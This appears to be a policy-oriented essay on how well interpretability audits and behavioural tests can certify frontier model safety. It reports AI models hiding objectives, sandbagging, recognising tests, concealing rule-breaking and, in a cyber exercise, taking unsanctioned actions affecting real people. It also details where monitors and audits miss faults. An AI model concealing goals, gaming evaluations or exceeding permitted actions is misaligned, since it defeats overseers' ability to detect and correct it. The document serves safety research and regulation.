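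These results leave open whether a model has many mechanisms or researchers have many ways to describe one. Makou and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility on a simpler task, in which a model is given a series of tokens, then the start of the same series again, and must continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, some using tokens that were common in the training data and others using rare ones. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups of circuits shared were enough for at least 99 percent of the performance. The team concluded that the search software had been selecting more or less arbitrarily among interchangeable parts.

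To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, depending on a cue. Six of these models used separate groups of components for the two rules, and the tests detected this. The tests could still have missed very small differences or differences within a single component.

Chen and colleagues lean towards the other view, that a model contains many partly redundant mechanisms. The two studies share an author, Jingcheng Niu, but they used different tasks and methods, so both may be right. The difference hardly matters to a developer that wants to describe how a model chooses a name, but it matters a great deal to a regulator that wants the developer to disable a behaviour, because a second mechanism would keep producing it, as head B does in the toy case. A rule that accepts circuits as evidence should therefore require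 the developer to look for other circuits that produce the same behaviour, for instance by repeating the search with a penalty for overlap, and to report what it finds. Until then, the developer can claim that its circuit is one way the model produces the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it.

### An algorithm that fits any network

Researchers can also explain a model as an algorithm with named steps. For the choice of names, the algorithm might first record whether the person giving the drink was mentioned first or second, and then output the other name. To test this explanation, a researcher replaces the recorded value with the one from a different sentence, makes the matching swap in the network's activations, and checks whether the algorithm and the network then give the same answer. If the answers nearly always match, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction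 of the network.

The matching swap needs a map, $\phi$, that translates activations $h$ into a form in which the algorithm's variables occupy separate places. The researcher swaps one of those places and translates back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}(\text{swap}(\phi(h))).$$

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can, roughly, rotate the space of activations but not bend it. The definition of causal abstraction does not require maps to be linear.

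Without a limit, the test becomes almost worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm for a task can then fit any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions hold well enough for language models in practice, though they note exceptions.

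Their experiments produced a more surprising result than the theorem. They fitted flexible maps to untrained language models, whose weights were still random. These models could not choose the right name, yet the algorithm for choosing it matched them 100 percent of the time, because the map had supplied the ability. Similarly, a long enough code book can turn any string of random letters into a sonnet because the book already contains the sonnet.

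Some results were more encouraging. A map fitted on one set of names mostly failed on another, as one would expect if it had memorised its examples. Linear maps fitted untrained models much less well, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues tend to read this as support for linear maps, but say they cannot justify that formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

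An examiner could catch the worst abuses with little effort by having the developer declare in advance what kind of map it allows, test the explanation on inputs unlike those used to fit the map, and repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanation fits the untrained copy equally well, its fit is not evidence of what the model learned. Lan and colleagues recommend similar checks against meaningless models for interpretability research in general.

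However, Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models store some concepts non-linearly. If a rule accepted only linear maps, a developer could comply fully and still miss a dangerous concept stored in another form. Permitting flexible maps would allow explanations of almost anything, and nobody has found a principled way to decide how flexible the maps may be.

### Two published accounts of one network

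Experts also sometimes accept wrong or partial explanations. In the best-documented example, two peer-reviewed papers gave different explanations of the same small networks, which learn to combine permutations. Such a network receives two ways of rearranging, say, five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back. A year later, Stander and colleagues concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that send a given object to a given place, and use these to narrow down the answer.

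In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the papers by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues had both described individual neurons correctly, but that neither had explained precisely how the neurons worked together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the step in which the network multiplies the matrices as a black box. The account by Stander and colleagues allowed many settings of the weights, including some that would perform badly. Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller account that implies both sets of observations.

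Researchers have tested explanations by writing a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation shows which cases must turn out alike, so the program can skip most of the calculation. The program also measures how far the real network departs from the explanation and lowers the guaranteed accuracy to match. Even a false explanation therefore can't produce a guarantee higher than the true accuracy.

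On 100 networks trained with five objects, the explanation based on families guaranteed nothing for any of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. The researchers examined those and found that many computed the answer differently from how the explanation described.

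Stander and colleagues supported their account of a network by intervening on its internals. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results again appeared to support the account. This should worry anyone drafting a rule, because a developer could submit such results in good faith and they would be weak evidence. A regulator should ask what the same experiment would have shown if the explanation were false.

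A guarantee of this kind is the closest thing the field has to a boiler test, because it yields a number and a developer gains nothing by submitting a false explanation. A poor number is harder to interpret. The program's calculation may have been too pessimistic, and the explanation based on families contained real insights even though it scored zeros. The greater difficulty is applying the method to frontier models. The networks tested have one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs, so an examiner could have tried every input. Each input also has a known right answer, whereas no one can list all the possible requests to a frontier model, let alone the right response to each.

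### Tests, benchmarks and reporting standards

Some researchers have responded with stricter tests, such as the formal statistical tests for circuits published in 2024. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary. These failures suggest the tests are useful, since a regulator learns little from a test that every circuit passes. But passing does not show that a circuit is the only one. The two circuits from Chen and colleagues both met the usual standards but had almost nothing in common.

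Shared benchmarks such as MIB have a related weakness. Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks tend to reward either a match with one known circuit or the smallest circuit that works, which presupposes that there is one right answer. An official can learn from a high score that a developer's tool compares well with others, but not that the developer's account of its own model is correct.

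Lan and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit the research itself. They propose a public platform for material that papers seldom include, such as failed replications, small corrections and objections. Those discussions would be used to develop guidelines. Software would record which claims depend on which assumptions and warn everyone relying on an assumption that turns out to be false.

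Other fields already have standards for reporting and rating evidence. In 2001, biologists agreed on the minimum that a paper must report about an experiment with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is. A similar reporting standard for circuits could require a developer to state all six of the choices that Miller and colleagues listed. Another team could then repeat the test, or change one choice and see how the score changed.

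Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, in reply to possible objections that it is too early for standards or that standards would discourage new ideas. They also say that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until it has been tried and refined in practice, and that passing a checklist should never count as proof. They don't yet know whether enough researchers would take part. Their caution is a good reason for lawmakers not to copy today's guidelines into a statute as a definition of truth. Requiring developers to disclose their methods is much safer, because it doesn't depend on agreement about which method is best.

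### Several true explanations

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same moving bodies starting from different quantities and make identical predictions. They likewise suggest that an explanation of a network might be good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does. They also mention stricter alternatives, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out, but doubt that a unique answer is always achievable.

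Orgad and colleagues take the practical view further. They would judge research on internals partly by the decisions it makes possible and by whether anyone has shown that those decisions work. A developer that says an explanation lets it remove a fault should remove the fault, do so more effectively than by rewriting the instructions or training the model further, and show that the model's other abilities are intact.

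This would suit a regulator in many cases. Two teams might use different terms to explain why the chatbot refused the nurse, but still agree on which questions it will refuse and what will happen if the developer alters a given head. The regulator would then not need to choose between them. If they disagreed about the effect of altering the head, an examiner could alter it and see who was right.

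The practical view is less helpful for a rule against catastrophe, which requires a developer to show that the model has no other route to the dangerous behaviour. Activation patching can show that a route exists, but to rule out others, a developer would have to search everything the explanation leaves out. Wang and colleagues could not check every combination even within a circuit of 26 attention heads.

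## How much of a model can an audit of its internals cover?

An auditor can find a fault by examining a small part of a model, but to show that the model has no such fault, she would have to examine every part where it could be. Safety rules usually require showing that faults are absent. An understanding standard certainly would, and even under the EU's code of practice, which requires only that risks be acceptable, there must be some reason to believe that nothing serious has been missed. Current tools cover a fraction of a model's internals, and researchers cannot say precisely how large that fraction is.

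A clean audit still counts for something. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an audit catches a share $d$ of such faults and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has the fault even though it passed is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}.$$

If a model has a 10 percent chance of having a fault, an audit that catches half of such faults and finds none lowers that chance to about 5 percent. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take an audit that catches about 99 percent of them. The 10 percent is an invented figure, and nobody knows $d$, the share of faults an audit catches, for frontier models.

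### What a sparse autoencoder does

Most large attempts to list the contents of a model have used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of fixed directions. It approximates each activation $h$ by

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. In the classic version, training lowers

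$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and name the feature. When the nurse asks her question about painkillers, an auditor might see one feature for medicines, one for overdoses and one for refusals.

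The usual measure of an autoencoder's success is the share of variance in the model's activations that its copy explains. The share is 1 when the copy is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always using the average activation. This is a poor measure of coverage because an autoencoder can leave out a rare concept that accounts for 1 percent of the variance and still score 0.99.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three of them explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3 of 3,200. The fourth found nearly all the features. When some features occurred more often than others, as one would expect in real text, the fourth design found only 43 percent of the features and the other three found 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the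 features they found were the most frequent ones. This bias is a problem for a safety audit, because a feature that matters only when someone asks for help with a weapon is likely to be rare.

Auditors can close part of the gap in coverage by narrowing the search to one subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general autoencoders for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B with others trained only on clinical text. The general autoencoders missed structure that they could in principle have captured. The clinical ones captured more of it and made smaller errors, but a larger share of what they missed was non-linear, meaning that no sum of fixed directions would reproduce it. An auditor worried about biological weapons could presumably train autoencoders on biology texts, which would cover that subject better but would not cover subjects she hadn't thought of.

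### Thirty million features out of a billion

The best-known estimate of coverage comes from Amodei's April 2025 essay. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which he described as a medium-sized commercial model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures,

$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 3\%.$$

The true share could well be lower, since Sonnet was not small and a billion was his lower figure. Williams and colleagues imagine a circuit that detects a regulator's test and conceals an ability to write malware. It needs at least one feature for being tested and one for malware. If each had an independent 3 percent chance of being on the list, the chance of both being there would be 0.09 percent. Autoencoders don't pick features at random, so the odds would be better for common concepts and worse for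 rare ones.

The estimate is a useful warning but not a measurement, because the billion is a guess and the 30 million is a count of features whose number depends on the tool. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that a larger autoencoder may learn both concepts that a smaller one missed and narrower combinations of concepts that the smaller one had already learned. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for medicines and another for overdoses. A larger one can add a third for overdoses of medicines, because autoencoders are trained to use few active features and this one replaces two. The auditor then has a longer list of features but knows nothing new about the model. A rule that required developers to identify half of their model's features would therefore set a target that nobody could measure, and a developer could move towards it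 just by training a larger autoencoder.

### Following one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features also leaves out how they work together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these interactions for single answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. They built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million features replaced the neurons, and graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead.

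That is good evidence about one prompt, but the method gave the team "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Part of the shortfall comes from the method itself. The graph has an "error node" that nobody can interpret wherever the stand-in fails to match the real model. The stand-in also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph cannot show why the model attended to one earlier word and not another. The researchers then prune the graph and group its features by hand.

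Covering a quarter of the prompts also does not amount to covering a quarter of the model. The researchers chose the prompts, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample. Each graph holds for one prompt only, and a frontier model accepts more prompts than anyone could trace.

The same study shows how hard it is to learn anything from a failed search. In about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, the researchers found that Haiku had activated features for the rhyme word before starting the second line, which suggests that it planned ahead. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the tool had missed the plan. An auditor who looked for plans to deceive and found none would face the same uncertainty.

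### A simpler tool for a known danger

If the auditor knows what she is looking for, she may not need a list of features. She can instead use a linear probe, a formula that gives each activation $h$ a score, $s = w \cdot h + c$, with weights $w$ fitted to labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders for recognising requests with harmful intent. They trained on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and tested on a similar number with different disguises. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous text.

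Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. Ordinary probes did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, so the reconstructions had probably lost information about harmful intent.

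In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result under conditions chosen to favour autoencoders, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. Smith and colleagues cut back their basic research on autoencoders but kept using them to explore puzzling behaviour. They had earlier used autoencoders to notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting.

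These results are partly good news for a regulator. Probes take little compute, and Smith and colleagues expected that developers could use them to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour. But a probe needs labelled examples of the danger, so it can only detect dangers its makers have thought of. Autoencoders appealed to auditors because they seemed able to reveal what nobody had thought to look for, and an auditor must be able to find such things to say that a model has no hidden faults.

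### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's newer method also searches without a list of suspects. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One copy reads an activation and describes it in English. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

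$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|h - R(V(h))\|^2,$$

where $V$ writes the description and $R$ turns it back into numbers. The descriptions explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance at the layer the pair was trained on, which leaves 20 to 40 percent that the English text does not carry.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by starting both copies on a summarising task and by penalising the writer for drifting too far from ordinary language. They found that the descriptions contain false statements. For example, when the passage is about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore looked for repeated themes and then checked them by other means.

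Researchers tested the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations by editing one while the model was writing a couplet about a hungry rabbit. They changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and pushed the model's activations along the difference. The model then wrote a line about a mouse roughly half the time. The descriptions therefore capture some of what influences the model's output, but an auditor could not rely on any single one.

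### Games with a planted objective

Auditing games are the most direct way to measure what an audit can catch. In the Anthropic game that Amodei described, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high ratings in ways its developers would not want, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only black-box access.

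So the winners had two advantages, and the result does not show how much each one helped. Training data can reveal a model's objective to someone who never looks at its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents acting as auditors. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more often than agents that could not, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. This is clearer evidence that access to internals helps, but it comes from one model, and the people who made that model work at the same company as the people who made the tool that produced the descriptions.

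A second game tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors could not identify the sandbagging models with black-box access alone. A model that hides an ability by giving wrong answers looks from outside much like a model that lacks it.

### AuditBench

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models and an AI agent to investigate them. Each target is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers implanted the behaviour in each model using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained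 each model not to confess, either by showing it examples of good denials or by a harsher method that also penalised confessions.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each target 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
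| None, ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | No | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of an answer in the target's mouth, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

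The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did were sometimes useful on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and with the milder method. There they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. Against the harsher method, they made the agent perform slightly worse. Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

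Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, except with one target that was biased against AI regulation. The agent noticed the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 of 16. Another target cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed a relevant feature, for the format of programming-contest inputs and outputs, but this didn't help because the agent kept asking general questions about coding. An audit therefore depends on the person or program reading the output as well as on what the tool can reveal.

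On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and with the harsher method, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Under the formula at the start, the best overall rate would lower a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault to about 4.5 percent, and the average rate on the hardest targets would lower it only to about 8 percent. Even these reductions are generous, because the agent knew that each target had a planted behaviour and got ten guesses. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report one where there was none, or whether she could recognise a model without one.

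A real audit might do better, because Haiku is a small model, the agent worked within a tight budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more work on the tools would help. But the targets may have been unusually easy. Further training on a narrow subject leaves traces that simple tools can detect, whereas a fault that emerged gradually over the whole of training might be spread more thinly through the model. The comparison between black-box and white-box tools may not hold for such a fault either.

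"Black-box" is also a little misleading here. To have a model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, an auditor has to remove the formatting that marks who is speaking, and a company's public service may not allow that. An outside auditor might therefore have to negotiate for access to the best tools in the table, even though they don't reveal the model's weights.

A method from November 2026 requires access to a model's weights but not an explanation of them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a restricted set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, after which hidden behaviours appear in the model's output. The auditor need not know what triggers the behaviour, and the training examples need not resemble it closely. If this works on frontier models, it would partly address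 Hubinger's worry about a trigger that no tester can write. So far it has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other auditing methods.

### Internals in system cards

Anthropic also reports work on internals in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The clearest example of what this work can add is the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The output of early versions showed that the model sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another foreign language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that, well before the first Russian word, the model was persistently representing the user's first language as Russian. Following that lead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the fault to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

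The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, went further. According to the online summary *White-Box Interpretability*, its auditors used an autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, with features they had named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, reports that when the model broke rules, features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active even if its written reasoning gave no sign of them. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

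A model's internal features can provide information that a transcript may lack, such as whether the model deleted a file by mistake or while representing the deletion as forbidden. Those two cases need different remedies. But the researchers chose the features' names, and a feature that is active on texts about concealment could be active because the model is considering the risk of concealment or reading about it, rather than concealing something. In most of these cases, the auditors also had a suspicious action to start from. The main exception is a model's suspicion that it is being tested or graded, which Anthropic has found in activations when nothing in the text revealed it.

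Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, came with another set of white-box analyses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complained that such ratings come down to "vibes" once the data are in. Outsiders have had less information. METR (2026) evaluated an early version of the model through an API, and also used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR signed off on it. METR assessed how well the model could do AI research and found a substantial improvement over the previous model on tasks whose results can be checked, but this work could neither confirm nor refute what Anthropic's staff had concluded from the model's internals.

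Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues only that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training process itself and an alignment assessment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they fail for different reasons, but several could fail together if a model could recognise tests and behave well in all of them. The report lists unnoticed evaluation awareness among its limitations.

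The report makes a weaker claim about faults that appear only in particular circumstances. It argues that their expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it concedes that some may be harder to find than the company expects. These faults would also be the hardest for an auditor of internals to rule out, because the relevant features might never become active while she was watching.

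### Nanda's argument

Neel Nanda once believed that research on internals was the only realistic way to make very powerful AI reliably safe, but he argued against this view in 2025, soon after Amodei's essay. The argument for the view is that a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, but its computations should be much harder to fake. Amodei compared questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

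Nanda accepts the criticism of behavioural tests but objects that people seldom apply it to tools for inspecting a model's internals. These tools make errors and miss concepts, and their users cannot show that nothing has been missed, even when the model isn't trying to obstruct them. He concludes that neither approach will be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people, where high reliability means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants both, because a flawed check on internals may catch faults that a flawed behavioural test misses. Reading a model's chain of thought seems to him an easier place to start.

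His case for using several layers depends on whether the layers miss the same faults. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 40 percent of hidden faults and checks on internals miss 60 percent. If the misses are independent, 24 percent of the faults escape both ($0.4 \times 0.6$). If the checks on internals catch only faults that the tests also catch, 40 percent escape and the second layer adds nothing. The evidence so far is mixed. On AuditBench's hardest targets, all the methods tended to fail together, but descriptions of activations helped agents find a concealed objective, and Mythos Preview's internals showed concealment that its written reasoning did not.

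Orgad and colleagues put more weight on internals. They argue that alignment concerns what a model is really optimising for, so it "cannot be fully established without interpretability", and they doubt that black-box tests alone can find hidden triggers. The sandbagging game gives their view some support. But even if auditors do need to look inside a model, doing so with today's tools may not be enough, and the coverage figures are strong evidence that it isn't. Likewise, the AuditBench results fit Nanda's view but don't show that auditors can do without work on internals, only that it was the weaker of two weak methods at finding faults planted by researchers.

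Nanda makes a large exception to his pessimism for AI researchers. He does not feel able to predict what thousands of them could do, and imagines them inspecting every feature of a model one at a time. The auditing agents are a small step towards this. More labour would help with the features that nobody has read, but it would not by itself recover what the autoencoder missed.

### What an auditor could sign

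An auditor today could truthfully certify what she did and what she found. She could name the model version, the layers she examined and the tools she used, and state how much of the variance those tools reproduced. She could list the behaviours she looked for and the inputs she tested. If she found a fault, she could describe it and report whether changing the suspected features changed the model's behaviour as she predicted. For a danger she had defined in advance, she could report how often her probe was right on examples outside its training data.

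An auditor who found nothing could say so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly said that the company had "not found evidence" of the most serious kind of jailbreak. But she could not certify that the model has no hidden objective, or that her list of its dangerous abilities is complete. Her certificate would also cover only the weights she examined, and developers often keep training a model after the first audits.

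An auditor who finds no faults would also have to report what share of hidden faults her whole procedure catches and how often it flags a sound model as faulty, so that a regulator can judge how strong her evidence is. She could estimate the first figure by having colleagues plant faults in copies of the model, and the second by mixing in unaltered copies. These estimates would hold for faults like the planted ones, but she would have to leave the first figure blank for faults that arose on their own in a frontier model.

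## Can tests of behaviour stand in for understanding?

If auditors cannot certify what is inside a model, a regulator could test what it does instead. The case for this is strong, because a model harms people through what it writes and does, whatever the computation behind it. Two inspectors can give a model the same thousand requests, score the answers by the same rules and compare results. A law can set the pass mark in advance, as boiler rules set a pressure. Regulators also approve medicines on trial results when nobody knows how the medicines work. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

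### Why drug trials work without a mechanism

A drug trial has to show whether patients did better on the drug than they would have without it. Nobody can observe the same patient both ways, so researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. If the groups are large enough, they differ in little except the treatment, so a clear difference in health is evidence that the drug caused it.

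People who test models can do better than random assignment, because they can give identical copies of a model two requests that differ by one word and see what the word changes.

Trials also depend on a stable product. Pills in the pharmacy contain the same compound as those in the trial, and a manufacturer that changes the formula has to go back to the regulator. A model's weights stay fixed between updates, but a developer can replace them within weeks, rewrite the system prompt overnight or connect the model to new tools. A test result holds only for the combination of weights, prompt and tools that the testers used. A regulator could tie approval to one version and require new tests after each significant change, which would be expensive but feasible.

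The third condition is the hardest to meet. A trial must not mistake the effect of being observed for the effect of the drug. Patients often feel better just because someone is treating them, so researchers give the comparison group a dummy pill and don't tell anyone who has which. Both groups then have the same expectations, so comparing them cancels out the effect of those expectations. This does not work for a model that recognises a test. The regulator wants to know how the model acts when it believes nobody is testing it, and a second set of tests that it also recognises would not reveal that.

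### How much ten thousand clean tests prove

Even a model that never recognised a test could fail too rarely for testers to notice. Suppose it fails at a rate $p$, and testers draw $n$ requests independently from the same mix that real users send. The chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

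| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. Society can tolerate 300,000 failures if each one means refusing a nurse a fact she could look up, but even one may be too many if it gives someone real help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Drug regulators have the same problem. A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. They can wait for those reports because each bad reaction harms only one patient.

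The bound also fails if the tests are not independent. Ten thousand requests made by rewording a hundred originals may provide little more evidence than a hundred independent tests, for which the bound is 3 percent.

It also fails if the tests do not resemble real use. In the late 1950s doctors in many countries prescribed the sedative thalidomide, whose maker had not tested its effects on a foetus, and thousands of children were born with damaged limbs. Attackers make this problem worse for models because they look for requests that the testers did not think of. Red teams search for such requests too, and they find far more failures than random sampling does, but the formula does not apply to their results. If a red team finds nothing, the regulator learns that this particular team found no failure in the time it had, and cannot calculate a failure rate from that.

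### What a model can do and what it would do

The statistics assume that the model is not trying to influence the result. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) works out when testers can drop that assumption. He distinguishes capabilities evaluations from alignment evaluations. A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself and keep running without help. An alignment evaluation tests when it would try, including whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

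Hubinger again proposes training the model on the task, this time to reveal hidden abilities. In his example, testers write a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, split them at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. To keep hiding the ability, the model would have to predict how training would change its weights and reason in a way that prevented the change. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that such tests should remain trustworthy until AI is well beyond human ability, unless somebody gives a model a way to edit its own weights.

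The method is weaker for tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate. Testers then have to let the model make attempts and reward the good ones, which doesn't work if the model never makes a good attempt. Hubinger suggests starting with some human examples, even weak ones, so that there is something to reward.

None of this works for alignment, because the training would change the tendency that the testers want to measure. If they train a model to accept correction and then find that it accepts correction, they have learned only how it behaves after that training. They have to observe the model as it is, and Hubinger concludes that such a test can be trusted only if there is a separate reason to believe that the model is not gaming it. He wanted that reason to come from evidence that the developer understands the model.

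In 2023 he thought regulators could manage for a while with tests of ability, since a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals. That argument has since become weaker, at least for cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, ran a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off, had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

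Tests can therefore reveal bad conduct, even if a developer objects that the model thought everything was simulated. Mythos 5 did often reason that way, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct in a test does not deserve the same weight, because a model with bad tendencies also has a reason to behave well when tested.

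### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, is now common. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and agent tasks. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

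These scores may overstate what a model notices without being asked, because the researchers asked it directly. They could also understate it if a model answered dishonestly, which nobody has ruled out. The method also affected the results, because every model tended to take records produced by Claude models for real use, often enough to change the ranking.

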